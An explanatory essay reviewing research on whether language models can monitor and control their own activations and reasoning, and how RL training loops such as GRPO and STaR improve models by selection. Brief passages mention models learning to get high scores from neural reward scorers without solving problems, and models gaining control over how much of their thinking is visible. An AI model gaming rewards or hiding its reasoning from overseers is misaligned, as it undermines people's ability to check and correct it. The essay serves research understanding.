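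In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They first chose a direction in the space of a model's activations, such as the one that best separated descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They then showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for that sentence fell along the direction. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels and measured whether its activations moved along the direction towards that label.

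When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved, and more examples moved them further. The moral direction was the easiest to control. In a second version, the researchers replaced the model's sentence with a random one from a dataset, so that the model could not get the right activations by writing suitable text. The effect was then much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers, though it grew with model size and in deeper layers. Control was also not very precise. For the directions along which activations varied most, prompts aimed at some other direction usually had a larger effect than prompts aimed at the direction itself.

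Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, doubt that this was control over internal states. The examples show that one label goes with kind acts and the other with cruel ones. A model that detects this pattern will write about a kind act, and its activations will look "moral" because the text is. Replacing the model's sentence with other text does not fully remove the problem, because the model may still be preparing to write something kind, and traces of that plan could show up in its activations while it processes the replacement. Lindsey makes a similar criticism and concedes that his own experiment is open to it. He tried to limit the problem by telling the models that they need not write anything related to the word.

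Aoki and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the text gives nothing away. The model has to output the same fixed sentence 50 times, and after each attempt it receives a score, which it must try to maximise. A classifier reads the activations and estimates the probability $p$ that they belong to, say, a positive sentence and not a negative one. In one condition the score is

$$s_1 = \lfloor 100p \rfloor$$

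which is $100p$ rounded down. In another it is $s_0 = 100 - s_1$, which rewards the opposite state, and in a third it is random. A person who saw the whole conversation could not work out what the score measured. The model could in principle do so, because the relevant information is in its activations.

The classifier's reading often rose over the 50 turns, but on sentences from film reviews it rose in all three conditions, including those with random scores and with scores that rewarded the reverse, so a rise alone was not evidence of control. The researchers therefore compared the two opposite reward conditions at the final turn. They made 120 comparisons across four models, three datasets, five layers and two outcomes (the classifier's reading and the model's own verdict on the sentence). The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45 of them, more than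 half of which came from the film reviews. The largest Qwen model did much worse than the smallest, with 6 significant results out of 30 compared with 19.

All the shifts in the classifier's reading were small, with a Cohen's $d$ below 0.5. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. If the values follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.5 means that a random reading from the condition with the higher average is higher than a random reading from the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

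Li and colleagues had already concluded from the gap between their two versions that freely written text plays a substantial part in the control they measured. The small effects with a fixed sentence fit that conclusion, but the two studies differ in too many ways to compare their numbers directly.

The fixed-sentence test is severe, and Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that failing it does not rule out the ability. The model has to discover what to change as well as change it, and it has few ways to search because it must produce the same sentence every time, always picks the most probable token, and has nowhere to write down what it has tried. Li and colleagues add that neurofeedback in people and animals typically takes hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. The corresponding process in a language model would be a weight update, which none of these experiments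 allowed.

### Detecting a state without being able to change it

Models do somewhat better at introspective monitoring, though still not well. In another experiment, Lindsey added a concept vector to a model's activations while it processed a prompt, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The model had to report the injection before it wrote anything related to the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

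He also tested whether models use this kind of information without being asked to introspect. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models normally said it was an accident. But when he added the concept of bread to the activations from before the answer, they often accepted the word as their own and invented a reason for it. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly. Models seem to have compared the inserted word with a record of what they had been about to say. This test worked best at a different layer from the injected-thought test, which suggests separate, narrow mechanisms rather than a general faculty of introspection.

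Better monitoring doesn't necessarily improve control. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. The bridge still appeared in the lens, along with the word "damn". Across 40 forbidden concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. Before the training that turns the model into an assistant, the rates were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a sign that the model was registering its own failure. They acknowledge that the words might instead be a reaction to the instruction, in which case the model would not be monitoring anything.

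A clearer case involved the model's preferences. The researchers found questions on which Sonnet 4.5 had a definite view, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food costs low, and wrote the start of its answer for it, choosing the option it disliked. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens straight after the unwanted choice. The model then argued for that choice in 88% of cases. Some kind of objection was present in the activations but had no visible effect on the answer.

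### Changing course in written reasoning

When the opening words contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country, the same model instead corrected the mistake or ended its turn in nearly every case, which is online steering through text. It argued for the error only 3% of the time in the tests with wrong facts and wrong claims about other people's preferences.

Models were much worse at this a few years ago. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to solve problems, check their answers for mistakes and answer again, with no outside hint about whether the first answer was right. GPT-4 replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction,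 but they had used an answer key to stop the revisions as soon as an answer was correct.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that much of models' failure to correct their own mistakes came from lacking the habit of checking for them. The benchmark places the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models tested were far better at correcting the user's mistakes than their own, and this blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could usually recognise the error but nothing prompted them to look for it. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested models that checked their work only when a user told them to. Newer reasoning models learn to check their work and backtrack during training.

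These tests are limited because the experimenters planted the errors, and an error like a wrong capital city is easy to spot. It is harder to notice, three pages into a proof, that the whole approach is hopeless, so a model that catches every factual error might still stick with a bad plan too long. The results refute the old generalisation that models can't correct themselves without feedback, but they don't show how often a model abandons a bad plan at the right time.

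Written reasoning also partly compensates for weak silent control. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word-linked patterns from Sonnet 4.5, its results on school mathematics fell much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. A written intermediate result stays in the text, so the model does not have to keep it active. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are also gaining more control over how much of their thinking is visible in this text.

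### Which kind of control is weak?

The second premise holds up best for activations within a single pass, one of the three things that "control over thinking" can refer to. Even there, current models have some control, though little. They can often keep a named concept active or work out a small sum in the background. They are poor at getting rid of a thought on request, and they can barely move their activations towards a state that nobody has described to them.

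The premise that models lack deliberate control over their thinking is much weaker when applied to the course of a chain of thought. Models notice errors in their own text and act on them, but it is still uncertain how well they judge a long line of reasoning. An argument that relies on this version of the premise needs evidence from current models on long tasks. The results from 2023 can't support it, nor can experiments in which the model has to repeat a fixed sentence.

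None of the experiments tested control over the learning process. The models' weights were frozen, and the researchers chose the tasks, the scores and the number of attempts. A model that fails to raise a hidden score by repeating a sentence 50 times could be either good or bad at choosing which problems to practise on.

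## How can training improve a model that does not steer the process?

Training changes the weights, which those experiments kept fixed. It often takes the form of a loop with four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem many times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A verifier scores every attempt.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable.
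4. The updated model attempts more problems, and the loop begins again.

The model supplies the attempts. Everything else happens outside it.

### How selection raises the success rate

In the simplest version, developers discard the failed attempts and train the model to predict the text of the successful ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) works out where this leads. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes attempt $y$ when it gets problem $x$, and let $v(y,x)$ be 1 if the verifier passes the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Training then pushes the model towards

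$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,v(y,x)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,v(y',x)}$$

The probability of every failed attempt falls to zero, and the probabilities of the successful ones all grow by the same factor.

Two attempts are seldom word-for-word the same, so it helps to group them by approach. Suppose the model uses approach $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its attempts and succeeds with it at a rate $s_i$. Adding up the formula over all the attempts that use the approach gives a selection rule:

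$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i\, s_i}{\bar{s}}, \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j p_j\, s_j$$

An approach's new share is its old share times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. Approaches that succeed more often than average therefore gain share, and those that succeed less often lose it.

For example, a model might have two ways of answering algebra word problems. Approach A, writing out an equation, succeeds 60% of the time, but the model uses it in only 20% of attempts. In the other 80%, the model uses approach B, guessing from the numbers in the question, which succeeds 10% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, A produces 120 correct answers and B produces 80. The model is then trained on these 200 correct answers. Since 60% of them use approach A, the model uses A 60% of the time in the next round.

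| Rounds of training | Share using A | Share using B | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 59% |

The ratio of A to B grows sixfold each round, because A succeeds six times as often as B. The overall success rate levels off at 60%, since nothing in the example improves A or introduces a better approach.

The same algebra gives the size of each gain:

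$$\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar{s}}$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the success rates, weighted by how often the model uses each approach. At the start it is 0.04, and dividing this by 0.20 gives the first rise of 20 percentage points. A variance can't be negative, so in this idealised setting no round of selection makes the model worse. The gains depend on differences in success between approaches, and they shrink as one approach takes over. Population geneticists use the same rule for natural selection, with reproductive success in place of $s$.

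No step requires the model to detect that it has two approaches, identify which one works, or even have access to its scores. Usually, the score goes straight to the algorithm that adjusts the weights and never appears in the model's prompt. In the neurofeedback experiments, by contrast, the scores appeared in the prompt but the model's weights were fixed.

The model's abilities still matter a great deal, because the model writes both the equations and the guesses. If it never wrote an equation, the verifier could select only guesses. The loop also changes how the model answers other problems, because the same weights serve every problem. A model that has learned to write equations for questions about trains will tend to write them for questions about wages too.

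### How closely do real models follow the rule?

The rule assumes that each approach has a fixed success rate and that training exactly copies the proportions of the successful attempts. Real training is less exact, and Chen, Li and Zou (2025) tested how well the rule holds in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and hard mathematics problems, and sorted the answers by reasoning pattern. For example, one pattern on some geometry problems was to check each inequality right after calculating it, and another was to calculate them all before checking any.

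Chen and colleagues measured a pattern's success rate by giving a model the opening of an answer that followed the pattern and letting the model finish it. Training made the models use patterns with higher success rates more often, while the rates themselves often barely changed. They also proved that training can converge on the most successful pattern in a simplified model that first chooses a pattern and then carries it out. Models that start out weak may take much longer to converge.

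A more controlled experiment qualifies the assumption of fixed success rates. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented a number system with 11 elements and scrambled symbols, so that a small Qwen model could not rely on arithmetic it already knew. In some problems, the model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They taught one copy of the model to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards, and a third to do either at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on longer problems.

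The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model with both strategies reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem, because it learned to work forwards when given the start and backwards when given the result. Selection can favour different approaches for different problems, which the example with A and B leaves out. Attempts that used the right strategy but still failed also became rarer, so a strategy's success rate can rise with practice. This second effect was smaller and appeared only when the training problems were harder than those the model had already seen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge.

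### From Go to written reasoning

The best-known predecessor of these loops is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. It began with random moves and saw no human games. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. After each game, training adjusted its network to favour the moves that the search had rated best and to predict the winner more accurately. The rules of Go determined the winner. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

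Language models can write many solutions to a problem with a known answer. *STaR* (2022) used such solutions in a training loop. The model saw a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, then wrote its own reasoning for a large set of problems, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Problems that the model always failed would have added nothing to the training set, so the researchers gave it the answers to those, asked for reasoning that would justify them, and added that reasoning to the set.

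The limits that *STaR* describes follow from the selection rule. The loop requires a model that sometimes reaches the right answer through sound reasoning, and GPT-2, an older model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. If every approach always fails, there is nothing to train on. Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a sound approach succeeds 60% of the time and guessing succeeds 50% of the time, the ratio of sound reasoning to guessing grows by only a fifth each round, compared with sixfold in the example. Much of the training text is then bad reasoning that happened to end in the right answer.

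### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method on a much larger scale. Its researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by taking a model trained only to predict text and training it further with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). However, the model's original training text already contained plenty of human reasoning.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed rules scored each attempt. A mathematics answer had to match the known answer, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model also got credit for putting its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts of the text, but no rule scored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score the attempts, because in long training runs models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a network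 without solving the problem.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not simply discard the failures. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The algorithm makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the rest less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of them has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 get the same reward, the question has no effect on the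 direction of training. A further term in the calculation discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

Training lasted 10,400 steps, during which the model made more than five million attempts. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a number. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the score reached 86.7%.

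People steered the run from outside by choosing the questions, writing the scoring rules and deciding when to stop. After 8,200 steps, they doubled the maximum length of an answer, and the model's scores jumped. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which did not lower its score because readability was not scored. To address this in the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted. R1 also went through several other stages of training, and Nature Asia gives its final score on the mathematics benchmark as 79.8%.

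The model still depended on outside help, but that help came from people who read its answers and watched its scores, and they didn't need the model to report on its own thinking. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) supports a similar point mathematically, though that was not its aim. For an idealised version of GRPO, it derives a formula for the model's chance of success on a question in each round, based on the model's chance in the previous round and the reference copy's chance. The formula has no term for the model's insight into its own reasoning.

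### Models that write their own problems or lessons

R1-Zero depended on a supply of problems with known answers. In several later systems, the model produces the problems too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. A task might be to predict what a Python program will print, to find an input that leads to a given output, or to write a program that fits some examples. The researchers' software runs each proposed program and rejects it if it has faulty syntax, does something unsafe or gives different results on different runs. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so Python serves as the outside scorer and no person has to supply the answer.

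*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses the same division of labour for questions that take several web searches to answer. It starts with two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does, and questions that are easy for the solver earn less. This pushes the proposer towards harder questions as the solver improves. The training uses no questions written by people, but both copies depend on a search engine and the documents it finds.

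R-Zero, a 2025 system that works on mathematics problems, relies even less on outside input. One copy of a model writes the problems, another attempts each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. A program still tallies the answers, but it cannot independently check whether the most common one is right. If the solver makes the same mistake in seven attempts out of ten, the loop will train it to make that mistake more often.

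In all three systems a model sets its own exercises, which is a form of control over its learning. Training makes it better at this by making the proposals that earn a reward more probable. So a training loop that nothing inside the model steers can produce a model that sets its own exercises well. The researchers still decide what makes an exercise good, for example by rewarding problems that are hard but solvable.

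A related system, SEAL, writes its own training text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications and trains on that list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers have the model write several lists for each passage, see which one leads to the best answers, and train the model to write more lists like it.

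The researchers tested SEAL on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Training on the passage alone raised the share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages in each, the model's notes raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). About half of the improvement over the passage alone therefore came from writing notes at all, and the other half from selecting among ways of writing them.

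In another test, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles, including the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Its choices led to a correct solution 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards. With the best settings people had found, the model solved all the puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles that were solvable with good settings, and the final test had only eight, so the exact percentages mean little.

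SEAL comes closer than the other systems to a model that directs its own learning. Zweiger and colleagues note that the best notes and settings depend on the model's current weights, but the model is given only the passage or puzzle. It learns which notes and settings tend to work without access to the weights they change.

The outside scorer here is a set of questions and answers that comes with each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too while the passage is still in its context. They also report that the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones. Their scoring did not take this decline into account.

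### Could learned checking be doing the work?

By the end of its training, R1-Zero behaved much as if it controlled its thinking. Its answers had become far longer, and in them it reviewed earlier steps and tried alternatives. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. One intermediate version stopped partway through some algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started again.

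This could support the view that self-improvement requires control over thinking. When a model checks a step or abandons a failing approach, it is steering its reasoning as it works. The loop may have worked because it taught the model to steer, in which case the model did need control and gained it through training.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, provide the best evidence for this view. They trained two models of about 3 billion weights each, one Qwen and one Llama, to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy and received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

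The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before training, and its gains coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the habits mattered.

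To give Llama these habits, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them, briefly trained Llama on the solutions, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. When the researchers instead used placeholder text of the same length, Llama's score stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length did not cause the improvement. During reinforcement learning, a model that had seen all four habits came to check and backtrack more, but set subgoals and worked backwards less.

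In the most surprising version, Llama first learned only from solutions that had the right habits but failed to reach the target. It improved just as much as it did after learning from correct solutions. The selection rule may explain this result. The brief training only had to make checking and backtracking a regular part of Llama's attempts. Reinforcement learning then scored those attempts against the real target, so it could remove the errors and keep the habits that led to success. A habit that never appeared in the attempts would have stayed absent because, as Gandhi and colleagues write, reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

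The experiment is fairly strong evidence that checking and backtracking helped these models improve at Countdown. The game mostly involves trying combinations and rejecting them, so these habits may matter less in other tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to vary with the task. The gains had another source in the arithmetic experiment in *Select and Improve*. The forward and backward procedures that the model learned included no checking or backtracking, and most of its improvement came from matching the procedure to the problem.

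### Habits and control on request

A driver who has learned to look in the mirror before changing lanes does it out of habit, which the situation triggers without her deciding to look. She also has deliberate control, which she can direct at a new goal, such as looking twice or describing what she sees when her instructor asks.

R1-Zero and the Countdown models acquired at least a habit. This habit steers their reasoning as it unfolds, so it is real control over the course of a chain of thought. But the training rewarded only right answers. It never required a model to drop its first idea after ten lines, for example, or to check only every second step. The models may be able to do such things, and newer ones quite possibly can, but their gains in these experiments are not evidence of that ability.

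Habits can also change in ways that are hard to see from the text. Early in training, Qwen commented on failed attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it tended to try one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. It must still have been comparing each result with the target, but counting its comments would suggest that it had stopped checking.

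The objection is therefore partly right. Control over thinking matters to self-improvement, because some models improved much more once they had a habit of steering. But this doesn't show that a model must have such control before it can improve. The loop strengthened the habit by selecting for right answers, as it would any other approach that worked, and the models did not direct this process.

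For the loop to work, the model had to already check its work and backtrack occasionally. Qwen had learned to do this from its original training text. Llama needed a little help from people and another model, but only once. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement without any Countdown examples by giving Llama 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages in which these habits were common. The same amount of text without the habits produced little improvement.

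### Did people understand the wheel they were improving?

People can improve things by selection too, and in 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show that improvement does not require understanding. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student. The average speed on a student's last attempt rose steadily, from about 124 metres an hour at the start of the chain to 146 at the end, not far from the maximum of 154.

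After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Those at the end of the chains scored no better than those at the start, with about 4.5 right answers out of ten. In a second set of chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels were no faster. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the hub and where the centre of mass lies. Most of the theories covered only one of these factors, and students who inherited such a theory tended to explore only the settings it suggested.

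Later experiments have cast doubt on the claim about understanding. A group in Lyon noticed that the test offered "no difference" as an answer for every pair, although it was never correct, and suspected that this had distorted the scores. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that when they rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option, understanding improved along with speed.

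Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the experiment in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). They found no link between the speed of a student's wheel and the student's score on the test of wheel pairs, but the written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. They concluded that the original test had measured the wrong skill, because it asked students to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

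The wheel experiment therefore does not prove that people can improve something without understanding it any better. Still, in the original experiment, passing on explicit theories did not speed up improvement, and a rise in understanding alongside speed does not show which caused which. The students were also not tinkering blindly. *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, in Scientific American, reports the researcher Olivier Morin's objection that they avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel down. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, accepts that intelligence plays some part but thinks the evidence still favours gradual cultural improvement. Like the students, language models do not tinker blindly, because their attempts draw on a great deal of knowledge.

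The comparison with training has other limits. The wheel has only two properties that matter, so a few generations of students could come close to the best possible design, whereas a language model has billions of weights. The students also saw their speeds and chose what to try next, but R1-Zero's input never included its scores.

This understanding was also of a wheel, not of the students' own thinking. Only the Gothenburg experiment touched on their thinking. In one group, the researchers interrupted the students to ask how they had reasoned when they placed the weights, because talking about a task might improve understanding of it. By the last two generations, that group's results were much the same as the others', but with only six chains in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit.

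## What stops a model that is retrained on its own outputs?

In the algebra example, the success rate levelled off at 60% because there was no better approach left to select. Real training loops level off too, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that models lack introspection. But a loop can stall for other reasons. Training may only make a model reliable at what it could already do, or the model may judge its own answers poorly. Its training text may lose variety from one generation to the next, or the scores may contain too little information for it to learn much. Better control over thinking would help with some of these problems far more than with others.

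### Does selection add abilities or only make them reliable?

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can, in a sense, solve it already. Researchers measure this kind of reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is 92%. So pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large $k$ roughly measures what the model can solve at all.

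Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an automatic checker. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

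A model given many attempts can guess the right number by chance, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that the base model answered correctly, it had found at least one sound solution to 24. The base model also assigned a high probability to the answers that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had only concentrated the model's output on reasoning it could already produce, an effect called sharpening.

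Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@256 is over 99%. After training, it solves the first problem on 80% of attempts and never solves the second, so pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The selection rule alone does not explain this loss, because it can only raise the success rate on any single problem. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a method that works on common problems can displace one that works only on a few rare problems.

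If training could only sharpen a model, the problems the base model can already solve would set a limit, though a high one. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. They did get past the limit by training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model. This raised its pass@k at every $k$ they tested, so a model could learn new methods from an outside source.

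*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from the chip company Nvidia, argued that much longer training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one such run, which used about 16,000 hours of processor time on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its scores stalled or fell several times. The researchers replaced the reference copy that the model had to stay close to, penalised answers that never ended, and doubled the number of attempts per problem, and the scores often started rising again. Pass@1 eventually rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The run shows that some plateaus come from the training procedure and that people who watch the scores can remove them, though it doesn't show what the base model could have reached with more attempts.

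It is hard to prove that a language model's new method was absent from the base model, because nobody can check everything the base model learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented puzzle. The puzzle's rules replace short strings of letters with single letters, for example "dff" with "b", or do the reverse. At first, the model was trained only on chains of single replacements. In reinforcement learning, it then had to reduce a long string to a target letter. Its reward depended on the final letter and the format of the steps, not on whether each step followed the rules. On the harder problems, the full series of single replacements exceeded the answer's length limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

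The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" straight into "a". A version trained only to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off. Successful attempts can contain invalid steps, and imitation copies those too. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, also compares successes with failures, so it is less likely to reinforce steps common in failed attempts.

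Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The trained model solved 27 of 40 problems within 16 attempts at the easiest level that required shortcuts, and 4 of 40 at the hardest. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

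The new procedures still needed parts the base model had already seen. In the letter puzzle, shortcuts emerged only if the base model had seen reductions follow one another in chains. When it had seen about as many reductions but with less chaining, few shortcuts appeared.

On ordinary mathematics problems, losses elsewhere make such gains easy to miss. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO similarly lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%.

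Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the limit to the choice of training problems. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem cannot expand the range of problems the model can solve, but it can make the model less likely to try other methods. When they trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Since these attempts gave the model no correct answer to copy, the algorithm made the observed wrong answers less probable, which made other answers more probable.

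*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) offered an explanation for the conflicting results. Training on hard problems does the most to extend the range of problems a model can solve, but long training on them makes the model forget how to solve easier ones. The gains are visible in an unfamiliar domain, where the model has little to forget, but forgetting can cancel them out in mathematics, where base models are already strong. This explanation fits both Yue and colleagues' results and those from the letter puzzle.

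Researchers still disagree about this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could combine familiar steps in a new way without representing errors any differently. Selection can therefore help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but in many runs on familiar problems it mostly makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

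Better control over thinking would ease this limit, because a model that could deliberately set aside its usual method, a form of online steering, would produce more of the unusual attempts that selection depends on. But the successful remedies mostly changed the training problems or the settings, and researchers chose them by looking at scores. Control over activations would not stop a weight update from erasing a rarely used method, nor would it provide a building block the model had never learned.

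### What if the model marks its own answers?

All of these experiments used a reliable checker. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied loops in which the model scores its own answers and then trains on the ones it approves. Whether such a loop can work depends on what they call the generation–verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, such as the share that are correct. Let $f_g$ stand for the same answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. Then

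$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, then reviews them and approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so 50% of the kept answers are right, compared with 40% originally, and the gap is 10 points. Training on the kept answers would still help, even though the model approves most of its mistakes. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, 40% of the kept answers would be right and the gap would be zero. Training on them might make the format more consistent but would teach the model nothing about which answers are correct. If it approved wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap would be negative and training would make the model worse. The selection rule still operates in such a loop, but it favours the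 approaches that the model approves, whether or not they succeed.

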